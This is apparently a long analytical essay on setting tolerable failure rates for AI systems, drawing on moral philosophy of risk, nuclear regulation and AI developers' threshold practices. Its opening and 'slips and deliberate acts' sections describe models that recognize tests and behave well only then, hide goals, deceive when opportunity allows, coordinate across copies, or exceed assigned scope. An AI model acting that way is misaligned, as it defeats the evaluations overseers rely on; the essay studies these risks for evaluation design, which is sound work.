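### When the system can recognize a test

The model may also affect when failures occur. If it can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each, its test failures aren't a random sample of its failures. Anthropic reports that models have recently become more likely to say they suspect they are in a test, although Opus 5 did so less often than three other recent models.

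Suppose a model acts badly once in 1,000 real tasks but never when it detects a test. If it detects 99 percent of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of one in 100,000, a hundredth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong number. If the model detected every test, it could pass a billion of them and still have any failure rate in real use.

This could happen without a hidden plan, because training might have made the model more careful in situations that look like tests. But a model that deliberately waited for a good opportunity would be harder to detect than an outside attacker, whose failed attempts can alert the developer. Copies of the model might also recognize the same opportunity and act together.

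Building tests from real tasks makes them harder to recognize, but developers still need to check whether the model can tell them from real use. Christiano's method can also fail if the model recognizes the simulated environments, because it could then behave safely during the search and still cause a catastrophe in the real world. A payment limit enforced by separate software applies whether or not the model recognizes a test.

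## Whether it is acceptable to plan for some bad actions

If a medical assistant may give one dangerous recommendation in a million conversations, and patients have ten million conversations with it a month, its developer is planning for up to ten patients a month to receive dangerous advice. The argument that this can be acceptable goes as follows:

1. Every useful system has some chance of acting badly.
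2. Releasing a useful system is permissible if its benefits outweigh the harm it can be expected to do, and the harm is fairly spread.
3. Some systems with a failure rate above zero meet both conditions.
4. So a failure rate above zero can be permissible.

Every useful system has some chance of acting badly, since a good enough forgery can fool even a well-designed assistant. But developers can rule out some particular bad actions, for example by using separate software to cap an agent's payments. If a developer could easily have blocked a failure this way, it can't excuse the failure as inevitable.

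The condition about benefits is too weak. Suppose an assistant saves hundreds of lives a year and causes ten deaths, and a change to its instructions would prevent nine of those deaths with no downside. The benefits outweigh the harm even without the change, but releasing the assistant unchanged would be wrong. Lee-Stronach states in *Morality, Uncertainty* that if one of two acts is less wrongful and otherwise just as good, only that act is permissible. By this principle, the developer has to compare releasing its system with releasing safer versions of it, as well as with releasing nothing.

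Whether a particular system meets the conditions is a factual question, and it is hard to answer if the system's rarest failures could be enormous. The deeper disagreement is over whether benefits can ever justify this kind of harm.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Some moral theories prohibit certain acts whatever the consequences. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Such a theory has to cover cases where someone isn't sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three possible rules for these cases and finds fault with each.

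If any chance of a violation makes an act wrong, almost every act is wrong, because almost any act might, for instance, break a promise the person has forgotten. If an act is wrong only when it is certain to be a violation, the prohibition almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a threshold, such as requiring people to be at least 95 percent sure that an act violates no prohibition.

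*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises a problem for thresholds, which Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. It is right to shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, but absolutely forbidden to shoot one who doesn't realize the danger. Suppose the threshold is 95 percent, you are 96 percent sure that each skier is guilty, and the two probabilities are independent. The rule then permits each shot on its own but forbids shooting both skiers, because the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 percent.

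The problem grows with the number of acts. In mid-2025, ChatGPT gave a billion responses in less than ten hours. For a 95 percent chance that none of a billion responses is a violation, a model needs a failure rate of about one in 20 billion. At a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of no violations falls below 95 percent after about 51,000 responses.

Huemer makes the same point about courts. Suppose the acceptable risk of punishing an innocent person is 5 percent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 20,000, a thousandth of that risk. Over millions of trials, they would still almost certainly punish someone innocent. If the 5 percent limit applied to all convictions together, jurors would have to demand more proof as the number of trials grew. An assistant that followed such a rule might help one patient in the morning and refuse another the same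 help that evening.

### Judging each act separately

Tarsney replies that people should judge each choice separately. A theory that forbids lying forbids it even when one lie now would prevent the same person from telling five later, so it doesn't add up violations across choices. So if each shot is permissible, taking both is also permissible.

Tarsney says that a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet still makes two choices, as long as he could also have shot either skier alone. If he can only shoot both or neither, he makes one choice, and the threshold forbids shooting both. Tarsney admits that this result is very counterintuitive.

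A developer is in much the same position as the marksman who must shoot both or neither. By releasing a model, the developer settles in advance how it will handle billions of requests, and can't release only the good responses. Tarsney's reply therefore doesn't help the developer, though it might help a model that decides one request at a time.

A defender of absolute prohibitions could instead say that the prohibitions cover only intended harm. On this view, they don't apply to most AI failures. The developer of a medical assistant, for example, foresees some wrong doses but doesn't intend them. Huemer objects that probability still matters when someone deliberately harms a person without being sure that the person is innocent. If a bank's AI agent deliberately freezes the accounts of suspected fraudsters, the bank must still decide how large a chance of innocence is acceptable.

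### Giving a life a very large but finite weight

Another way to keep strict priorities is to cap the total weight of lesser harms. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) use ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, to defend the view that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains how this can work. One headache counts as 1 unit of harm, two as 1.5, three as 1.75 and so on, so the total never reaches 2.

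If a death counts as 1,000 units, no number of headaches can outweigh a certain death. But a one-in-1,000 chance of death counts as 1 unit, the same as a single headache. Once the chance of death exceeds one in 500, or 2 units, no number of headaches outweighs it. This threshold follows from the values assigned to the harms, so it doesn't have to be chosen separately.

As Smith points out, this method gives different people's wellbeing different weight. The third person's headache hurts as much as the first person's but counts a quarter as much. Suppose an assistant that only saves people minor trouble gives fatal advice once in a billion responses. After two million responses, the expected number of deaths reaches 0.002, and because of the discounting, no amount of further convenience can justify continuing. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, two million responses would take a little over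 a minute. Only benefits as important as the harm, such as lives saved, could justify a longer deployment.

Treating a death as infinitely bad would be worse. Smith describes a doctor who must choose among three cures whose chances of killing the patient are 20 percent, 1 percent and one in 100 million. Any of these chances multiplied by infinity is still infinite, so the calculation gives no grounds for choosing the safest cure. A developer that treated deaths this way would have no reason to prefer a model that rarely kills over one that often does.

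Huemer's own solution is to give every moral reason a finite weight. If certainly violating a right has weight W, a probability p of violating it has weight p × W. W can be so large that only extreme benefits outweigh it. Small risks also add up consistently. This is close to limiting expected harm. But it also means that enough small benefits can outweigh a life, which many believers in absolute prohibitions reject.

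### Ignoring a risk and accepting it

A developer might try to avoid these questions by treating a very small risk as *de minimis*, meaning small enough to ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) object in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that the same risk can look negligible to each small group but be substantial for the whole population.

Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 AI assistants one at a time. Each has a one-in-200 chance of causing a death this year, which the regulator considers negligible. Together they cause five deaths a year on average, and if they fail independently, the chance of at least one death is over 99 percent. To avoid this, the regulator would have to consider every present and future assistant together, but Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody can predict enough to do that.

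They also compare two playground paints that differ only in that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. Someone who ignores tiny risks has to call the paints equally good, though the risk-free paint is plainly better. For the same reason, a developer should install a free fix that reduces its failure rate from one in a billion to one in ten billion.

*On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* (Aven and Seif, 2022) defends the de minimis principle as useful in practice, and *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to that defense. A tolerated failure rate doesn't depend on who is right, because tolerating a risk is different from ignoring it. Lundgren and Stefánsson note that people may accept a medicine with a high risk of side effects if its benefits are great enough. The risk still counts in that decision. A developer with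 a tolerated failure rate should likewise keep counting the failures it tolerates and comparing them with what it would take to prevent them.

### When the failures fall on a few people

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer Jackson and Smith by arguing that moral constraints protect individual people, not groups. On this view, a court system can be permissible even though it will almost certainly punish someone innocent, as long as no particular person faces too high a risk.

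Huemer shows that limiting each person's risk isn't enough to limit total harm. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer choose at random one of ten cities to destroy, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Only shooting the man would break the limit, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has just a 10 percent chance of dying, even though destroying a city would kill a million people.

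But a limit on the total can hide an unfair distribution. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice to 0.01 percent of its users each year. If the failures are random, everyone has a one-in-10,000 chance of receiving it. But the overall rate would be the same if all the failures fell on the 0.2 percent of users who write in a dialect that the model often misreads. Each of those users would then have a 5 percent chance, and everyone else would have none.

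Philosophers disagree about whether to judge such risks before or after we know who is harmed. Much of the debate takes place within contractualism, the view that a rule is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. Suppose an assistant saves each of a million people an hour a week, but one of them will die from its advice.

- **Judging beforehand (ex ante):** each person gains about 50 hours a year in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of death. Many people would accept that, so nobody has a strong complaint.
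- **Judging afterward (ex post):** one person has lost their life, while nobody else has gained more than some free time. The victim's complaint is much stronger than anyone's complaint about losing the assistant.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends a version of the beforehand view. Judging afterward would rule out many ordinary activities, such as driving, which kills some people for the convenience of others. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the dilemma. Judging by actual outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, but judging by expected outcomes may turn contractualism into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

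Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that judging a plan by each person's risk beforehand gives moral importance to irrelevant information about who people are. Suppose a developer knows that one user in a million has an allergy that its assistant will overlook. On this view, the release is acceptable while the developer doesn't know who that user is, because everyone's risk looks tiny. Once the developer learns the user's name, that user faces near-certain death and can object, even though the death is the same either way. A developer could therefore benefit from not finding out whom its model fails. Suikkanen proposes comparing the harms people actually suffer as well as the risks they have to live with.

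The beforehand view may also have trouble explaining why victims deserve compensation, as *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues. If the victim had no reasonable objection to the risk, it isn't obvious why the developer owes them anything when the harm occurs.

These disagreements affect which failures a developer should fix first. Suppose an assistant with ten million users fails 1,000 of the 20,000 who write in the dialect and about 1,000 of the rest. One fix would prevent 600 failures among the rest, and another would prevent 500 among the dialect speakers. The first prevents more harm, but the second cuts the dialect speakers' risk from 5 to 2.5 percent, while the other users' risk is already about one in 10,000. John (2014) discusses this conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*.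 He argues that the beforehand view matches our intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all.

Whichever view is right, a standard should limit the failure rate in groups that a developer can identify, as well as the overall rate. That takes much more testing. By the rule of three, showing that the rate among dialect speakers is below 0.01 percent requires testing 30,000 of them without a failure. A random sample would need about 15 million users to include that many, so the developer would have to recruit dialect speakers deliberately. It would also have to choose which groups to check, since it can't test every combination of language, age and illness.

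### Slips and deliberate acts

A firm should have someone check the books of an accountant who mistypes one entry in 1,000, but it should dismiss an accountant who steals from one client in 1,000, even if the typing errors cost more money. The theft is evidence about what the accountant will do whenever there is a chance to steal unnoticed.

A failure rate counts a model's mistakes and its deliberate deceptions alike, although they can be very different evidence about the model's goals. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a new model has a hidden goal that leads it to deceive people in one task in 1,000. Without such a goal, it does something that merely looks like deliberate deception in one task in a million. If the first task that testers examine shows apparent deception, the chance that the model has a hidden goal rises to 91 percent. If the task instead shows an ordinary mistake,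 such as a wrong drug dose, the chance stays at 1 percent, provided that models with and without hidden goals make such mistakes equally often.

A tolerated failure rate is the wrong standard when the bad action depends on opportunity. If a model deceives people only when it expects to gain a lot and escape detection, a low rate may mean only that it has had few good opportunities. Giving it more power could raise the rate suddenly, in every copy at once. The measured rate also becomes unreliable, because a model that deceives people may hide its other failures. In such cases, one confirmed bad action should prompt the developer to restrict the model and investigate, even if the measured rate is well below the limit.

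However, a model may not have the stable character we expect of a person. In AISI's simulations, one added sentence of instructions made GPT-6 Astra far less likely to attack outside projects. A deliberate bad action in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would act in others.

Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the new model has a narrow fault, which makes it deceive people just as often overall but only in one kind of situation, such as an impossible hacking task. The same observation then raises the chance of a hidden goal only to 9 percent, and the chance of the narrow fault to about 90 percent. If an investigation confirms the narrow fault, a rate for that kind of situation makes sense again. But 9 percent is still nine times the original estimate, so the developer shouldn't assume the harmless explanation just because it is more likely. These probabilities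 are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for current models.

### An allowance to use up

Engineers who set error budgets for online services intend to use them. A website with a target of 99.9 percent uptime can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it has been down for only ten, its engineers may release new features that could use up some of the remaining 33. If they use up the whole budget, they may agree to stop releasing features until the service is stable again.

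An error budget works well for websites because a short outage does little lasting harm and the people who put up with it also get new features, but it works badly for dangerous medical advice. Suppose an assistant with a limit of ten dangerous recommendations a month has been giving only four. Under an error budget, its developer could switch to a cheaper model that gives nine. This would endanger five more patients a month, and the developer's only justification would be that the total was still under the limit.

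A limit can instead be a ceiling, which the developer must stay below while still making any further reductions that are reasonably practicable. Being below the limit would then not be enough reason to let the rate rise. If a less cautious model gave useful answers to 100,000 more patients but made one more dangerous recommendation, the benefits to patients might justify the change. Developers could still adopt one useful feature of error budgets, the agreement to stop new releases when failures exceed the limit.

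### Absolute constraints and policies in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains a few constraints that Claude should never violate. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh the risks of most other requests by treating its response as a policy toward everyone who might plausibly send the same message.

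Suppose many people ask how a common phone scam works. If one in 100 is a scammer who learns little from the answer, while the other 99 learn to protect themselves, answering is the better policy. Now suppose people ask for help making a virus more contagious. If only one in ten million would misuse the answer, and each misuse would have a 1 percent chance of killing 100,000 people, answering would still cause an average of one death per 10,000 answers. That is far too many if the answer merely saves most people a little time.

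Evaluating policies rather than single acts suits a model better than a person, because copies of a model will answer the same question in much the same way every time, while a human expert who answers it once makes one choice. An evaluation of the model's policy therefore includes from the start the small risks that Jackson and Smith's threshold excludes when it is applied to each act alone.

The absolute constraints still need a threshold for how sure Claude must be that they apply. If Claude refused every biology question that had the slightest chance of helping someone create a biological weapon, it would block ordinary medical research, but if it refused only when certain, the constraint would be useless. It is sensible to apply the constraint to clear cases and decide doubtful ones by weighing the risks of a general policy for answering them. The exact threshold then matters less, because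 when the possible harm is enormous, weighing the risks will also lead Claude to refuse in cases just below it.

An absolute constraint doesn't guarantee a failure rate of zero. Anthropic can tell Claude never to do something and train it accordingly, but the training may not work every time. If tests suggested that a model would break such a constraint once in a billion responses, Anthropic would still have to decide whether that was rare enough to release the model.

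## Who sets the number, and what has been set for AI

Suppose a company and its critics agree to tolerate occasional dangerous advice from an AI medical assistant because it also saves lives. They still have to decide how often is too often. Tests may show that the assistant fails once in a million conversations, but they can't determine whether that rate is acceptable. People have tried to set acceptable rates by looking at the risks the public already takes, by asking the public, and by comparing the cost of prevention with the harm it avoids.

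### Looking at the risks people already take

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from behavior. By this reasoning, if people accept the danger of driving to get around, they should also accept a new technology that is just as useful and no more dangerous. Koessler and colleagues note that Britain's safety regulator reviewed everyday risks such as driving when it drew up its guidance on nuclear power.

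A regulator could use this method for self-driving cars. The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, is about one death per 3.7 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. If the regulator made that hourly rate the limit, a car that averaged 50 miles per hour would have to be twice as safe per mile to meet it. The regulator would therefore first have to decide whether to set the limit per hour or per mile.

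But people's behavior is poor evidence of what they find acceptable. Many people drive because they have no other way to get to work, and few know the risk. Pedestrians bear some of that risk without choosing it. And if a country spends heavily on making its roads safer, its people evidently don't find the present death rate acceptable.

Most of the regulators that Koessler and colleagues reviewed seemed to have copied a limit from another industry or country instead of studying behavior, which may be why so many limit one person's risk of death to one in a million per year. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly chance of one in a million of an accident with 1,000 deaths is acceptable. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, one in a billion is unacceptable, and the chance must be no higher than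 one in 100 billion to be acceptable. The two thresholds for acceptable risk differ by a factor of 100,000, and an AI developer looking for a precedent could choose either.

Copying a tolerated failure rate also requires a similar activity to take it from. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, which produces the same electricity. A general-purpose AI model has no such counterpart, because it does some of the work of a search engine, a tutor, a programmer and a doctor.

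Maritime regulators tried to account for some industries being more useful than others. They used aviation's revenue to estimate how much benefit it takes to outweigh one death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. If aviation earned $1 billion for each death, a shipping business that earned $100 million a year would be allowed one death in ten years. This method would work badly for AI. A free assistant that helps a million students earns nothing from them, and as Koessler and colleagues point out, a scientific advance may be worth far more to society than to the company whose model made it possible.

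### Asking people

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly about the risks. This method includes the views of bystanders, whose preferences can't be inferred from their behavior because they never chose the risk.

It is hard to ask people what failure rate they would accept, because few have a feel for very small probabilities. Someone may give the same answer about a risk of one in a million as about one in ten million, although the first causes ten times as many failures. Wording also matters, since "one bad answer in a million" sounds better than "2,500 bad answers a day," even though the two were the same rate at ChatGPT's scale in mid-2025. And if the question doesn't mention the drawbacks of a lower rate, the sensible answer is zero.

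Panels that meet several times could reduce these problems, because members would have time to learn what the numbers mean and to hear from people who depend on the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions proposals for panels like this, particularly for harms such as discrimination that tests of a model's abilities don't reveal. A panel still can't settle the matter alone, because its members may disagree and somebody has to decide whether a majority can accept a risk on behalf of the rest.

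### Weighing prevention against harm

Under cost-benefit analysis, a developer keeps lowering the failure rate until the next improvement would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that had used this method systematically, but they think it may be necessary for AI because no other industry is similar enough to copy.

The method requires a price for each harm, including deaths, and an estimate of how often each harm would occur. When a few enormous harms dominate the average, it may be impossible to estimate how often they would occur. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to decisions with high stakes and high uncertainty, and to harms that are hard to express in money. It works best for frequent, limited harms, where a developer can count the failures and calculate the cost of preventing them.

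For example, a stricter filter on an assistant's answers blocks more bad ones but also refuses more harmless requests. The invented figures below describe an assistant that would give 100 bad answers per million requests without a filter.

| Filter setting | Bad answers per million requests | Harmless requests refused per million | Extra refusals for each additional bad answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
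| Off | 100 | 0 | – |
| Loose | 20 | 100 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Strict | 1 | 10,000 | 2,250 |
| Very strict | 0.5 | 100,000 | 180,000 |

Let H be the harm from one bad answer and c the harm from refusing one harmless request. The total harm of a setting is H times the number of bad answers plus c times the number of harmless requests refused. Moving to the next stricter setting reduces the total harm if H/c is larger than the number in the last column.

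If a refusal costs a user $1 worth of trouble, the best setting depends on H as follows:

- At $10 per bad answer, such as a wrong opening time, the loose setting is best.
- At $1,000, such as a billing error that takes weeks to fix, the medium setting is best.
- At $100,000, such as advice that puts someone in hospital, the strict setting is best.
- At $10 million, such as advice that kills someone, the very strict setting is best, even though it refuses one request in ten.

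The tolerated failure rate falls from 20 in a million to 0.5 in a million as the harm grows. A single filter for opening times and medical advice will be too strict for opening times or too lenient for medical advice, so a company should filter them separately.

The cost of a refusal matters just as much. If one refused request in 10,000 comes from someone in an emergency, and that refusal does $100,000 of harm, the average cost of a refusal rises from $1 to $11. The strict setting is then better than the medium one only if a bad answer does more than about $25,000 of harm, instead of $2,250.

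A better filter also changes which setting is best, so a limit based on costs goes out of date whenever prevention gets cheaper. If a new version refuses a tenth as many harmless requests at every setting, the strict setting becomes worthwhile at $225. A developer who chose the medium setting for the old filter should then probably choose the strict one for the new filter, and the tolerated failure rate should fall from five in a million to one in a million.

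Published results can be used to estimate how many refusals of harmless requests a safeguard is worth. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, safeguards cut the share of attackers who succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent, which would stop about 215 of 1,000 such attackers. If refusing a harmless request costs $1 and each successful attacker does $5,000 of damage, the safeguards would prevent about $1.1 million of damage and be worth having even if they refused a million harmless requests. At $50 of damage per successful attacker, they would be worth at most about 10,750 refusals. Customers need a company's refusal rate as well as its attack success rate to judge the setting.

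### Britain's three bands

British regulators combine a fixed limit with a comparison of costs. The framework goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE (1988) published them and revised them in 1992.

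The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, still uses the three bands. The limits below come from its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

| Band | One person's risk of death per year from radiation accidents at the site | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above one in 10,000 | Considers shutting the facility down, and lets it operate only if there is no reasonable way to reduce the risk quickly |
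| Tolerable | Between one in 10,000 and one in a million | Checks that the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below one in a million | Checks that the operator's claims are sound, and usually doesn't press for more |

ONR distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk to get some benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it and will reduce it when possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is.

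ONR's limits apply to each person's yearly risk. Koessler et al. and Ziosi et al. both give the limits "per plant-year," which a reader could take to mean that a plant may kill a member of the public once in 10,000 years. If 10,000 people each had a one-in-10,000 yearly risk, one of them would die every year on average. Most neighbors face a lower risk than the limit, because ONR applies it to the most exposed person, such as someone who lives at the edge of the site.

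ONR has separate limits for disasters. The yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people is unacceptable above one in 100,000 and broadly acceptable below one in ten million.

An AI developer would need a limit on total deaths even more. Limits on individual risk work for nuclear sites partly because a limited number of people live near each one, whereas ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. If each user had a one-in-a-million yearly risk of dying because of its advice, which is the edge of the broadly acceptable band, about 700 people would die each year. At one in 10,000, the edge of the unacceptable band, 70,000 would die.

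### As low as reasonably practicable

In the middle band, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable," or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An operator may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would not justify spending $5 million a year on a safeguard that prevents $1 million of expected harm. ONR has no formula for gross disproportion, but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten, which came from evidence at the Sizewell inquiry. By that standard, the operator would have to spend up to $10 million to prevent the same harm, so it would have to pay for this safeguard.

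The bands are mostly policy, but ALARP is law and applies in all three. An operator whose risk is below one in a million must still make any reasonably practicable improvement, though inspectors will probably spend their time elsewhere. The limit is therefore a maximum, and operators are not entitled to let risk rise to it.

Koessler and colleagues cite complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful caution and holds back innovation. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review, reported that many people it consulted wanted a fresh look at how regulators apply the principle, especially at what "reasonably practicable" means. It also called for a revised view of which risks are tolerable, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

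ONR is responding by making the numbers look less like pass marks. Its *Consultation Document* (2026) changes "numerical targets" to "risk indicators" and the lower limit to a "Regulatory Focus Level." The consultation ended in September, and the law firm Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated safety assessment principles* (2026) gives December as the expected date for the final version. HSE (2025) is reviewing its own ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

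ONR doesn't use the framework for sabotage or theft, because it considers the plans of an "intelligent adversary" unsuited to numerical estimates. It looks instead at current threats, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and how much harm an attack could do. An AI developer could likewise use the three bands for an assistant's ordinary mistakes, but would need a different kind of limit for attacks, such as a maximum success rate for an attacker with a stated budget.

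The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) contains another exception that matters for AI. When a risk is uncertain, inspectors may focus on the hazard, meaning whatever could do the harm, instead of the probability that it will. For example, a regulator can find out how much plutonium a building contains even if nobody can say how likely it is to escape. AI developers have taken a similar approach.

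### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. For example, a model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage by more than one in 1,000. A capability threshold is an ability that would require a model to have stronger safeguards, such as being able to break into a well-defended company network without help. A capability is a hazard in ONR's sense. Whether it leads to harm also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves.

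Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds. Suppose analysts think ten criminal groups a year will attempt such an attack, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. If the total yearly chance of a successful attack must rise by less than one in 1,000, the model may raise each group's chance to no more than about one in 9,000. The developer then looks for the level of hacking skill that would help the groups this much and uses it as the capability threshold. A model above that threshold needs safeguards that bring the chance back down.

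This calculation also shows why the risk threshold is hard to use directly. A developer can measure a model's score on hacking tests, but it has to guess the number of groups. If there are 100 groups instead of ten, the model adds ten times as much risk with the same score on every test.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to set risk thresholds anyway. Risk thresholds concern the harm itself, while a capability threshold may restrict a skill that turns out to be harmless. They let a developer compare different dangers in the same units, so that it doesn't spend heavily on a small biological risk while neglecting a larger one from hacking. They leave the choice of safeguards open, so companies can look for cheaper and better ones. And a developer that fixes its limit in advance can't decide after a disappointing result that the risk is acceptable after all.

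The drawback Koessler and colleagues weigh most heavily is that the estimates are poor. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the criminals and terrorists who might use them. It is also unclear which consequences of a general-purpose technology its maker should be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues suggest that thresholds make most sense where a single event could do great harm and the developer provides the technology directly to users.

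A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The early history of nuclear power shows how strong that pressure can be. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk, describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission asked the engineer Norman Rasmussen to calculate the probability of a major reactor accident. In 1973, one commissioner said he would oppose publishing the study if it showed even one death. The next year, the commission's chair told Congress that the odds of a significant meltdown were less than one in a million. Later work showed that malfunctions at nuclear plants were much more likely than people had believed.

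The same history offers some support for making estimates, even bad ones. Rasmussen's method required engineers to list the chains of small failures that could end in disaster, and regulators could then inspect each link. This made the analysis useful for finding weak points long before anyone could trust its final number. According to the essay, the rate of malfunctions, most of them small, fell by more than a factor of four after the industry adopted the method in earnest, although other changes after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl may explain part of the drop.

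Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them until risk estimates improve. To make the estimates harder to manipulate, they suggest that companies ask a different assessor about each step of a possible attack, since someone who sees only one step can't easily adjust the answer to bring the total below the limit.

### What developers and the EU have adopted

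At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they kept the option of defining those thresholds by a model's capabilities. Koessler and colleagues found that year that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI defined what it called "risk thresholds" by what a model could do. Google had promised in 2018 to pursue risky projects only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks." This is a kind of limit, but an outsider could not check whether Google was keeping to it.

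Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still found that developers mostly relied on capability thresholds. Some companies treat crossing one as a reason to stop development or withhold the model, while others require stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. The same result could therefore stop one company from releasing its model but only require another to add a filter.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers must decide in advance what risk they will accept, compare their estimates with that limit and leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after testing, that the tests miss some of what it can do, or that people get around its safeguards. Suppose a developer's limit is one in 1,000 and its estimate is one in 2,000. If its tests could understate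 the risk by a factor of five, the true figure might be one in 400, so the developer shouldn't treat the model as within the limit. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own frameworks often have no such margin.

Under the Code, a developer may give the estimate as a probability range and an amount of damage in euros, or as a rating such as "moderate" or "critical." For high-risk uses of AI, such as some medical and hiring systems, the EU's AI Act calls for developers to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable," but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

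Many developers also measure how much risk a new model adds compared with their previous model or a competitor's, so the baseline moves with each release. If each release may be 10 percent riskier than the last, every increase will look small, but after ten releases the risk could be 2.6 times what it was. An absolute limit would prevent this growth in total risk, which Ziosi and colleagues warn could happen without anyone noticing.

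When developers do publish numbers, they tend to publish measurements, such as the attack success rates in Anthropic's system cards. These are useful, but they don't show what failure rate the developer would tolerate. A customer who reads that attackers succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts can't tell whether the developer would have held the model back at 1 percent, at 10 percent, or not at all.

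### A limit that outsiders can't see

In September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, where it did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given. OpenAI has not published the failure rate it would have accepted.

The decision is still evidence that OpenAI has a standard it will sometimes enforce against its own interests, because withholding a finished model costs money and gives competitors an opportunity. This gives customers who suspected that the tests were only for show some reason to reconsider.

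But outsiders can't tell from the decision how strict the standard is. Suppose they learned that a released model had gone beyond its scope in 2 percent of OpenAI's tests and the shelved one in 6 percent. The limit would then be between those two rates, provided OpenAI used the same tests and the same limit both times. Without the rates, they can't tell whether the limit is 5 percent or one in 100,000.

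Results from other testers don't fill the gap. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had a failure rate of 0 percent in OpenAI's own test and 29.2 percent in AISI's harsher simulation. A limit on the failure rate therefore means little until people know which test it applies to.

A company can also change a limit it keeps secret. If OpenAI later releases a revised GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model improved or the company relaxed its standard. Koessler and colleagues want companies to fix their limits in advance to keep them from justifying looser ones after the fact, but a company can abandon a private commitment when it no longer wants to keep it.

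OpenAI may have good reasons to keep its test questions secret, since it or others could train a model to pass them. It could still publish the class of bad action, the unit of exposure, the maximum rate, a general description of the test situations and the confidence it requires. If it considered that too revealing, it could give the limit to an outside auditor before testing began. The auditor could then confirm that the model had met the limit set beforehand, although the public would still not know whether that limit was sensible.

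That last question is hard to leave to the developer, because the developer earns money from a release while bystanders bear some of the harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the FAA, not the manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds for AI, though regulators would need far more information from companies to do it well. As long as each company sets its own limit in private, a developer that tolerates one serious failure in 100 tasks and a developer that tolerates one in a million can both say that their models met their safety standards.
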